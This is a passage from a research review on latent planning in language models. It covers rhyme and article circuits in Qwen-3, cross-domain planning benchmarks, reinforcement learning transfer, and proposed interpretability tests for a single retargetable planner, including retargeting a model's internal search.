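2. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. They cause attention heads to look back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end.
4. The heads bring forward features for the sound "-ayed".
5. These features promote words with that sound until the model writes one, and then end-of-line features stop the line.

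Several interventions support this account. In couplets that the models had rhymed successfully, suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line reduced rhyming to below 20% in every model but the smallest. Suppressing the features in step 2 had a similar effect on rhyming, without making the text noticeably less fluent. Activating the step 2 features early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual.

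Ma and Rui found the same dependence on the first line's last word using activation patching, which needs no transcoders, and extended the comparison to 32 billion parameters. When they patched the activations at that word in all layers, the share of completions with the new rhyme rose steadily with size, from 1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to 42% at 4 billion and 76% at 32 billion. Part of the rise may be because larger models rhyme better in general, since a model that rarely rhymes can't often produce the new rhyme.

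### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

The look-back circuit might still involve planning if the rhyme sound shapes the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by suppressing a couplet's rhyme features at the end of the first line and activating those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines ended on the new rhyme, or up to 60% counting near-rhymes. This is forward planning. The true effect could be larger because the rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them.

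Steering also changed the rest of the line. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than an ordinary random sample would. To test whether the new words helped set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and steered lines and had the model complete each one while they kept steering it. If the new words had helped, the model should have produced the new rhyme more often after the steered line, but it did so about equally often after both.

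The researchers also turned the steering off and had the model complete the steered lines again. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so lines written toward one rhyme could often still be finished with another. With the original lines, it used that rhyme nearly 100% of the time, but the difference exaggerates the effect of the context because the experiment included only couplets the model had already rhymed correctly. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed slight signs of backward planning, but the researchers conclude that none of the models does much of it in couplets.

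This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning in all 23 of their models, including Qwen-3 models. The difference may come from the tests. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line before asking for the missing word, so only the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, and the effect of its rhyme features may have been strong enough to mask a small contribution from the second line. Both results could be right if the models' second lines make their rhymes slightly more predictable.

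The two studies also found different results for "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between them even in their smallest models, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study never wrote "an". Maar and colleagues always included one example of each article in the prompt, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and kept only questions that small models could usually answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example, which would usually have contained "a". The size at which planning appears therefore depends partly on how hard the test is and how much the prompt helps.

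### Features for an upcoming word

Some of the couplet circuits in Qwen-3 14B contained features for a particular word instead of a sound. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features, which they call "say X" features, are used to plan short phrases. They activated these features at three to seven times their normal strength while models continued 100 openings of simple children's stories, a task that doesn't particularly call for planning.

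One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" features activated, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Activating the "dream" features produced phrases like "recurring dream" and "American dream". The researchers checked whether each continuation contained the target word, was coherent up to that word, and had changed the preceding words to suit it. They used a Claude model to judge coherence after finding that it agreed with their own judgements on 80% of a sample. They assessed the changes in wording by hand.

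Larger models produced the word more often, and when they used it coherently, they were more likely to adapt the words before it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of continuations passed all three checks. The results also depended on the strength of the intervention. If it was too strong, a model could repeat the word or insert it where it didn't fit. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the trend with size arises because larger models have more of these features. They suspect that the features work by promoting common phrases that end in the chosen word.

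These features were found in poems, but artificially activating them also worked in stories, so the machinery they act on is not confined to poetry. The features may therefore be shared between tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models use them when writing stories normally.

Activating the planning features from the article task had a different effect in stories. It often produced the planned noun, but much less often put "a" or "an" in front of it. A representation of the noun is therefore not always enough to make the model choose an article. The surrounding text may also need to call for an article, as "Someone who handles financial records is" does.

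### Piecemeal abilities with a common template

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and no unified mechanism. They think whether a model plans in a task depends on the model's capacity, the task's difficulty, and how much planning in that task would reduce the training loss. Larger models plan in more tasks, and they learn common ones first. The successful circuits still follow the same template, in which features for a planned word activate later features that adjust the words before it.

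This conclusion rests on uneven performance and on examining the circuits one by one. The researchers did not report, in the main text or the appendices, how many features the circuits for different tasks share. They also did not test whether disabling one task's circuit leaves another's working. The appendices do add more examples of unevenness, including the failure in Spanish and the missing measure-word features in Chinese.

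Uneven performance is weak evidence for separate planners, because a single planner could also fail at some tasks if it didn't always receive a goal. Many of the failures are of this kind. The mid-sized models fail on "an" when too few features for the noun are active, and the Spanish prompts activate few planning features in any model. In both cases, the problem arises before any shared mechanism would use the planned word to choose the word before it.

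The circuits for the article task and the couplets differ most clearly in mechanism. The article circuit starts from a specific noun at the current position, while the couplet circuit uses attention to retrieve a sound from an earlier line. But the couplet circuit showed little backward planning, so by the researchers' definition this mostly compares a planning circuit with one that doesn't plan. Comparing "a/an" with "is/are" is fairer because the models plan in both tasks, and those circuits look alike.

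The released data and code would make it straightforward to count the features those two tasks share, but the count might not settle the question. Features for "accountant" and "an" would appear in one circuit and features for "1" and "is" in the other, so the central features of each plan would overlap little, almost by definition. The answer depends on whether the connections between these features follow a general rule or are learned associations, one for each noun or number. The "nascent" circuits don't help here, because they show the same template at several model sizes but not whether its instances become more similar as models grow.

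The evidence therefore supports a shared template at each size where planning works, with the template covering more tasks as the models grow. It doesn't show whether the tasks also share components. If the circuits were merging, those for articles and verbs would have more components in common at 14 billion parameters than at 4 billion, and nobody has measured whether they do.

### Why next-word training may delay planning

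Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because it is demanding. A model must represent the later word and learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. An article has to match the noun's first sound, while a line of verse needs a context in which the rhyme makes sense. A model might therefore exhaust simpler ways of reducing its loss before it learns to plan backwards.

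They also point to teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token from the correct preceding text rather than from its own predictions. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model predicts the noun with the right article in front of it, and the mistake increases the training loss at only one token.

When the model generates its own text, choosing the wrong article also makes it less likely to produce the expected noun. Given the correct article, Qwen-3 models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time. Given the wrong one, even the best models did so only 30–40% of the time. This effect doesn't show up during training because teacher forcing gives the model the article from the training text, whatever it predicted.

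The extra error from choosing articles without planning can also be small when averaged over ordinary text. As a made-up example, suppose planning would save 2 bits of error on an article, but such a choice comes up once in 500 tokens. Learning to plan would then reduce the average error by 0.004 bits per token, and many simpler improvements could reduce it more.

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated a more severe version of the problem in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). Their models had to write out a path through a graph from a start node to a goal. Several paths leave the start, so to choose the right first node, a model must look ahead to see which path reaches the goal. With teacher forcing, every later node is easy to predict, because the model sees the correct previous node and only has to follow the path.

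The models learned this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. When given a wrong first node, the models followed its path even if it didn't lead to the goal. The shortcut let them predict the rest of the path, so little of the training signal was left to teach them how to choose the first node. Removing the correct earlier nodes from the input during training took away the shortcut, and models could then learn to make that choice.

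Choosing an article is easier than choosing the first node of a path, since the larger Qwen-3 models do learn to do it under ordinary training. Teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan without removing it. That pressure bears on how much a model plans, which is separate from how many planners it has. However, if stronger pressure made planning useful in many more tasks, the argument from compactness would favor a shared planner more strongly.

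### Larger models and reinforcement learning

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, so a poor early choice affects everything that follows and can lower the reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan, but did not test it. The closest evidence in their study is a comparison between base models and the instruction-tuned versions used in the main experiments. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the data, because the article task resembles ordinary text and the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

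Maar and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally increased their measures of planning. But instruction tuning can combine several kinds of training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of learning from self-generated text.

Theory gives some reason to expect an effect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) models planning as finding a path through a graph and analyses how different reinforcement learning methods change what a model learns. It identifies Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible step, as a promising way to produce plans that are both accurate and varied. These results don't predict whether a network would use one circuit for all its plans, although the framework by van der Weij and others suggests that more varied reinforcement learning favours strategies that work across environments.

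The Qwen-3 results are also limited because they come from one model family and one set of transcoders, and the circuit analysis stops at 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen note that some circuits are similar across families, such as those for two-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2B and the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they did not check this for planning circuits. The models were also not designed to differ in the variety of their training tasks, so the study can't test whether more varied training makes planning circuits merge.

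The tasks are also short. An earlier version of the study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, explicitly restricts its definition of latent planning to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, so it could plan in ways these circuits don't capture.

There is still little evidence on whether planning circuits merge in larger models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which introduces a method for translating activations into readable text, reports that the newer model Claude Opus 4.6 also plans to end its couplet with "rabbit". This extends the evidence for rhyme planning to a more capable model, but comparing its planning circuits across tasks would require tracing at least one other task in the same model.

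## One planner for many domains: trained policies and reasoning models

Tracing circuits is slow, and few researchers have compared planning circuits across tasks. It is quicker to test for a general planner by giving a network a kind of problem that was absent from its training. A collection of narrow planners should fail, while a retargetable planner should succeed at least sometimes. Classical planning, a branch of AI, suits this test because its problems come with complete rules and a program can check every answer.

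### Blocksworld and other domains

A classical planning problem consists of a domain and an instance. The domain lists the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions that can change them. The instance lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Researchers usually write both in a formal language called PDDL.

In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. The action "unstack x from y" has three lists of facts:

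- **Preconditions:** x is on y, nothing is on x, and the hand is empty.
- **Facts it adds:** the hand holds x, and nothing is on y.
- **Facts it deletes:** everything in the list of preconditions.

Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C, put it down, unstack B, put it down, pick up A, and stack it on B.

A classical planner is a program that finds such sequences, usually by searching. It accepts any domain in this format, so it is a retargetable planner, though a hand-written one. Most neural networks trained to plan handle only one domain. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026), networks trained on Blocksworld problems with fewer than 30 blocks could solve problems with 488 blocks without search. This result shows impressive generalisation to larger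 problems, but not to other kinds of problem.

A network can also learn a domain's rules without being able to plan. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to tell legal action sequences from illegal ones. They then extracted the learned rules, which an ordinary planner used to solve new problems.

### One policy for seven domains

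In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) built a neural policy that takes the domain description as input, along with the current state and the goal. At each step, it chooses an action and the objects to apply it to, without search. For each of eight domains, they trained a policy on plans from the other seven and tested it on the one left out.

They compared three versions, with the same network design and training data but different inputs:

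- **UNION** gives every fact type and action in the training domains its own slot in the input. What each symbol means is stored in the weights.
- **GADAR-BIND** describes each symbol by its role, such as which actions require a fact and which produce or delete it. It also links the objects in each available action to the preconditions they satisfy.
- **GADAR** adds direct links from actions that produce a fact to actions that need it, and marks how far each action is from the goal along these links. It also marks objects whose actions would achieve part of the goal or undo something true.

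The table shows the average share of test problems each policy solved.

| Policy | Domains it trained on | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| UNION | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| GADAR-BIND | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| GADAR | 58.3% | 22.6% |
| Separate GADAR model for each domain | 59.3% | – |
| Random legal actions | – | 3.3% |

UNION fails on new domains because it has never learned what their symbols do. Its preferred action was legal in fewer than 1% of the states it encountered there. Describing symbols by their role avoids this problem. In the domain Gripper, a robot picks up balls and drops them elsewhere, and in Miconic, passengers board a lift and depart. The two domains share no names, but in both, the first action produces a fact that the second needs. A policy that learns to use this pattern in one domain can recognise it in the other.

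GADAR-BIND also receives the roles, yet it does worse than random choice on unseen domains. Its input connects a producer and a consumer only through the fact type they share, and Mangannavar and colleagues argue that the network loses the information about which producer goes with which consumer. GADAR's input connects them directly but also adds the goal markings, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes.

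The 22.6% average depends heavily on Visitall, a domain about visiting places on a grid, where GADAR solved 68% of problems. It averaged 16.1% on the other seven domains, against 2.9% for random choice. It solved only 4% in Logistics, where loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure. A policy that ignores names can't easily distinguish these actions, even if only one is useful. Training on Logistics didn't help, so the representation seems to be the problem. Similar structure also isn't enough for transfer, since GADAR solved 19% of unseen Miconic problems but only 6% in Gripper.

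Matching the separate models is also a modest achievement, since an earlier policy designed for one domain at a time averaged 92.5% on comparable problems. Although the overall results were nearly tied, the effect of sharing a network varied widely by domain. It raised coverage on Visitall from 54.0% to 81.1% but lowered it on Spanner from 85.4% to 47.9%.

The more important comparison is between UNION and GADAR, which each use one network for all seven training domains and perform almost equally well on them. Only GADAR can plan in an eighth. Sharing a network across domains therefore doesn't guarantee a transferable planner, and performance on the training domains doesn't show whether a network has learned one. The researchers designed GADAR's common format rather than having the network learn it. They also measured only performance, so GADAR could still use partly separate circuits for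 its training domains.

### Language models trained on planning problems

Language models read a domain's description as text, so they can attempt problems in a new domain, which UNION can't. But they may still fail to solve them. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues trained Qwen-3-1.7B on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains (*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, 2026). The model then solved 82.9% of new problems from those domains and none of 500 problems from two others.

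On the unseen domains, the model wrote correctly formatted actions and rarely broke a precondition, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had apparently learned something general about legal actions but not how to choose among them to reach an unfamiliar goal.

The researchers tried to force the model to rely on structure by giving every training problem its own arbitrary names. Coverage fell to 71.4% on familiar domains and stayed at zero on unseen ones. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks plans didn't help on the unseen domains either. The result with arbitrary names, like GADAR-BIND's poor result, suggests that hiding names isn't enough to make a network learn to plan from structure. Ten domains may also be too few, since the small transformers in the regression experiments needed thousands of tasks before they switched to a general method. The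 model is small, too, and larger models do much better.

### Keeping the structure and changing the words

The renaming test checks whether a model depends on familiar words. It replaces the names in a domain but leaves the rules, legal actions and solutions unchanged. In Mystery Blocksworld, for example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and one block "craves" another instead of being on top of it. A planner that uses only preconditions and effects should do equally well on both versions, while a model that relies on training text about stacking blocks should do worse on the renamed one.

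Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that early language models almost always failed on Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the Blocksworld planning problems with the names changed. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. In Logistics, renaming cut its success rate from 94% to 52%. It solved 37.3% of Blocksworld problems when random strings replaced the names, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem.

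These problems had at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder ones, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The researchers wrote 360 new problems in eight domains and made a second version of each with the names replaced by random strings. The models worked without tools, and a program checked their plans. The table includes results for newer models that the researchers added in 2026, and for Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won part of a 2023 planning competition.

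| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the classical planner when the names were normal and almost as many when they were random. The results rule out the idea that language models plan only by association with familiar words. They don't establish a scaling law, because the models differ in training as well as size. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved about the same number of problems with normal names, but random names lowered DeepSeek-R1's score far more.

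A model could also pass the test by recognising the disguised domain and using a method it already knows. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, renaming should have hurt it much more in the domains it didn't identify. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group after renaming, falling from 104 to 97 in the four it identified and from 141 to 134 in the other four. Recognition therefore seems to explain little of the result, unless the model recognised the other four without naming them.

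However, all eight domains are public, and so are many similar ones. A model that has read about lifts, lorries and warehouses may have learned narrow methods that cover most of what a competition domain requires. The renaming test removes the familiar words but keeps the familiar structure, so it is less demanding than GADAR's test on a domain absent from its training.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a model may have a general planner but lose track of what the strange words mean before it can use it. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed Blocksworld's fact types a few at a time, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with none renamed to 40.0% with all renamed. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found that deliberately misleading names can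 sharply reduce strong reasoning models' success, even though the models can usually work out the original meanings when asked. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from interpreting the names while planning.

The newest models do well at some kinds of planning and poorly at others. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had perfect scores for execution and coordination without using tools, though their plans were about 8 to 13 moves longer than necessary. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 49.8% on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about topological relations such as enclosure. A single planner could produce this unevenness if the model represents some puzzles poorly, and every model did better on MindTopo's reasoning tasks than on its planning tasks. But separate planners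 of different quality would also produce it.

### Does practice in one domain help in another?

If several kinds of reasoning depend on one planner, improving that planner by training on one kind should improve the others. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested every copy on all four. In the logic problems, the model must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The puzzles cover 36 other types of task. The table shows the gain in accuracy during training, in percentage points.

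| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's maths whatever tasks it was trained on, but improved its logic and puzzle-solving a great deal only when it was trained on those tasks directly. Training that improved a shared planner should have produced more even gains. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model's training data already included a lot of maths but few logic problems and puzzles, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its existing maths ability.

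*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar division. Models improved at maths, code and science when trained on other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and questions about tables. The paper also cites evidence that even spurious rewards can improve a model's maths. If a model improves at maths after training on puzzles, that is therefore weak evidence that it uses the same machinery for both.

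Other experiments found larger transfer between some domains, and losses between others:

- In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8%.
- In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles helped with maths but not with code.
- A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), reports that training on maths raised performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% and lowered it on code by 3.23%.
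- In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model practised only puzzles after its initial training. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

General habits, such as working through cases or checking an answer, are a more likely explanation for the algebra result than an improved ability to plan moves, because the model remained poor at the games themselves.

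Transfer is weaker when the new task needs an operation the model wasn't trained on. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained to perform basic operations on data structures. This training helped little on a structure that also required a new operation, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. It also helped only modestly when the same kind of problem appeared as a story, such as one about travelling between planets through tunnels.

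Training on one domain can also damage another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, and it scored 38.3% on a science test, but further training on maths lowered this to 25.4%. When they trained on maths first and science second, the science score was 40.8%. The two domains must therefore depend on some of the same weights, although those weights can belong to circuits with different functions. Domains that interfere when trained in sequence can still help each other when trained together: accuracy on logic was 88.1% after training on logic alone and 95.4% after training on a mix of logic, maths and science.

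### A planner written out in text

The gains and failures make more sense if what transfers is a way of writing. Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them many more serial steps than a single forward pass. A model could use the extra steps to follow a general procedure, which for the three-block problem might go like this:

1. Propose an action: unstack B from A.
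2. Check it: C is on B, so the action is illegal.
3. Backtrack and propose another: unstack C from B.
4. Check that this is legal, write down the new state, and repeat until A is on B.

The same procedure works for a proof or a computer program, but the individual steps require different knowledge. The model has to know about blocks to propose a move in Blocksworld, and about algebra to check a line of it. The general planner could therefore be a pattern in the text, while specialised circuits carry out each step.

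A written procedure could improve performance in many domains without changing those circuits, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a model proposes the right action 70% of the time. Without checking, it completes the plan about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If it learns to catch every mistake and try up to five times at each step, it gets a step right 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵) and completes the plan 98% of the time. But if it proposes the right action only 10% of the time, it completes the plan about 0.01% of the time, even with the same checking and retries. Learning to check and retry would therefore help a great deal in domains the model already knows fairly well and hardly at all in others, much like the pattern Yang and colleagues found.

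In a real model, checking also depends on knowledge of the domain, and repeated attempts may fail for the same reason. The calculation therefore overstates the benefit, but poor checking would make the difference between familiar and unfamiliar domains even larger.

*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) describes a system that makes this division explicit. A small transformer runs in a loop with an external memory. At each turn, it reads one instruction from the memory and writes the resulting actions, any new instructions, and a pointer to the next instruction to read. It trains on these steps separately and never has to produce a whole plan at once. The system solved more than 99% of problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping part of it.

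The loop is the same in every domain, but it runs a different procedure in each. For Blocksworld, the researchers taught the transformer to put every block on the table and then build the goal, and for pancakes they taught it a sorting method. In a third puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, the general loop depended on a narrow skill, arithmetic. Most failures came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and these disappeared when the researchers handled the arithmetic separately. A reasoning model has a harder job because it must produce the procedure itself.

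Corrêa and colleagues found both general and specialised methods in Gemini's written reasoning. In Blocksworld, the model often started by putting every block on the table, a strategy that is useless in most other domains. It also wrote much more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. A planner that ignored names wouldn't need the extra text, so the model seems to use it partly to establish what the symbols do.

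### Inside a reasoning model

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied what happens inside a model during this process. They gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, 300 four-block problems under 15 sets of names. The model solved 96% with the normal names and 35% with the original Mystery Blocksworld names. Some sets were much harder than others, especially those that formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting.

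The researchers averaged the activations at the words for each action at regular intervals in the chain of thought. At first, the activations depended mostly on the words used to name the action. As the model reasoned, activations for the same action under different names became more alike, while activations for different actions became less alike. The convergence levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans.

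To test whether the model uses these representations, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged each action's late activations over all the names and added them early in new problems. Accuracy rose, by up to about ten percentage points for some names. The averaged activations helped more than activations taken from the same set of names, which suggests that the useful part is the action's role. Adding random noise in the early layers also helped, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings, so the clearest evidence comes from the layers after about the 20th, where the averaged activations helped more than noise.

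The model thus appears to build something like the role descriptions that GADAR's designers supplied by hand. A shared planner would need its input in a common format like this. But all the problems came from Blocksworld, so the experiment doesn't show that a "load" action in Logistics is represented in the same format, or that the same circuits use it.

The base model from which Alibaba developed QwQ-32B showed nearly the same convergence when given QwQ's chains of thought, so training the model to reason didn't create this ability. The training seems to have taught it to write the long text in which the ability becomes useful. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes the procedure a model writes out more than its underlying circuits.

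The procedure must still depend on something in the weights that makes the model stop and check, or abandon a line of reasoning. Kharlapenko and colleagues cite several searches for common components, including directions in the activations associated with backtracking and checking answers. If a model used the same components for blocks, proofs and code, it would have shared machinery for controlling when each step happens, even if each domain had separate circuits for proposing and checking.

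A model like this could solve problems in unfamiliar domains, keep working when names are changed, and improve at maths after practising puzzles, but so could a model with a single planning circuit that accepts any goal. Success in an unfamiliar domain is good evidence that a model isn't just retrieving stored plans, but the number of problems solved doesn't show which units found the solutions. Preventing the model from writing out its reasoning would narrow the possibilities, because it would disable a planner that exists only as a written procedure. A planner inside the network could still solve short problems, though so could a set of narrow circuits for familiar domains.

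## Observations that would show a single retargetable planner

Researchers have to intervene on the network to tell one planner from a collection of narrow ones. They could move a goal from one task into another, switch off the supposed planner, or train the model on new goals in one domain and see where else it improves. Most experiments so far have changed goals only within a single task.

### Moving a goal between tasks

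Suppose a model has to combine the numbers 2, 3 and 6 to make 20, and normally writes 3 × 6 + 2. In an unrelated programming problem, it has to write a function that returns 12. Researchers find the activations that represent 12 as the goal of the program and patch them into the number puzzle in place of the 20. The model might then write any of the following:

- 3 × 6 + 2 = 20. The transplanted goal had no effect.
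- 3 × 6 + 2 = 12. The goal reached the output but did not change the steps before it.
- 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. The model made a competent plan for the new goal.

Hanna and Ameisen saw something like the faulty sum in their story experiment, where the planned noun often appeared without the right article.

Even the correct sum would not establish a single planner, because the two tasks might share only a format for representing goals. The puzzle could have its own narrow circuit that accepts any number as a target. If the model represents 12 the same way in both tasks, that circuit would find the right sum by itself, with the programming circuit supplying only the number.

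A harder test uses a kind of goal that never appeared in the receiving task during training. If the puzzles always require an exact number, researchers could transplant the goal "any result above 30" from a programming problem. A retargetable planner should then write 2 × 3 × 6 = 36, while a circuit built for exact targets would be unable to use the new goal.

The success rate needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor is the rate after patching in a random activation of the same size, and the ceiling is the rate after patching in a goal from another problem in the same task. If, for example, the rates were 5% for the random patch, 60% for a goal from the same task and 45% for a goal from the other task, patching in the other task's goal would achieve (45 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 73%, of the possible effect.

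### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth proposed the most demanding version of this test as a way to align AI systems. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth suggested changing what a model plans for by editing its planner directly:

1. Find the model's internal concept for the desired goal, such as doing what the user intends.
2. Find the internal search process that accepts goals.
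3. Set the input of that process to the desired concept.

This edit should change the model's goal in every domain, whereas an ordinary transplant changes the goal of only one answer. If the model then pursued the new goal competently in poetry, code and route planning, that result would be hard to explain without a retargetable planner.

The proposal assumes the model has such a search process and that the model's concepts correspond to ones people use. Wentworth expected developers would have to write the target in terms of the model's concepts rather than pick it from a list. They would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search was only partly formed. Success would remove the risk that a model acquires a goal its developers didn't intend, but they would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try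 on a superintelligence.

Wentworth wants to edit only the "outermost call", which holds the overall goal. If researchers also replaced the goals of subproblems, a model planning the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle would lose the intermediate goal of reaching Sacramento.

One commenter argued that most of the work of planning may consist of generating plans, not choosing among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model generates ten plans and picks the best. If each has a 30% chance of achieving the usual goal, at least one will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). After the edit, the model picks plans by the new goal but still generates them for the old one. If each plan now has a 1% chance of achieving the new goal, at least one will succeed only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Researchers could detect this by adding a good plan for the new goal to the options and checking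 whether the model prefers it.

Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge of how to win. Someone could redirect its search towards having as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging winning positions would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. In reply to similar objections, Wentworth said that a general planner can generate new heuristics. Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on Wentworth's later post, suggested testing this by checking whether a system generates new heuristics for a new problem or keeps reusing a few old ones.

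A transplant can also fail because the goal is unclear. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* points out that a model may have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about. Early tests should therefore use goals that a program can check, such as a number or a location, and leave "what the user intends" for later tests.

The problems should also be unfamiliar, because a model that answers routine ones from memory may not use its planner.

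### Goals in a maze and moves on a chessboard

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. They found parts of the network that track the cheese, and by editing the activations there they could partly retarget the network to other locations.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports signs of lookahead in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network represents moves that should come later in the game, and interventions showed that these representations affect its choice of the next move.

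Neither result can show that a planner is general. Every goal in the maze is a location, so moving the goal shows only that the maze circuit accepts a range of locations. The chess network only plays chess, so its lookahead can't be tested in a second domain.

### Removing the planner or training it further

Researchers should run the ablation test in a domain they did not use to find the planner. If they identify candidate units while the model writes rhymes and programs, removing those units should also prevent it from planning routes. If the model can still plan routes, they may have found only what the first two tasks have in common.

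Disabling the planner should leave the model's knowledge and fluency intact. In Blocksworld, the model should still recognise an illegal move and describe the result of a legal one, but no longer find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. Copying out a finished plan is a useful control because it requires the same words and format without any planning.

In the training test, researchers train the model on new kinds of goals in one domain and measure its performance in others. Gains elsewhere could come from better general habits, so a stricter version would update only the weights of the supposed planner. If training those weights on routes also improved the programs and rhymes the model produces without written reasoning, the model would probably be using the same machinery in all three domains.

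The table shows what each arrangement predicts.

| Test | Separate circuits | Shared template | Shared parts | Retargetable planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant a goal from another task | No competent plan | No competent plan, unless researchers convert the goal into the receiving task's format | A competent plan only if the tasks share a goal format and the receiving circuit already handles that kind of goal | A competent plan, even for a kind of goal that is new to the receiving task |
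| Ablate the supposed planner | Planning fails only in the task that lost its circuit | Planning fails only in the task that lost its circuit | Tasks that use the removed part suffer, including some that need no planning | Planning fails in every domain, but knowledge and fluency survive |
| Train on new goals in one domain | Little gain elsewhere | Little gain elsewhere | Gains where the shared part was the weak point | Gains in every domain the model knows well enough |
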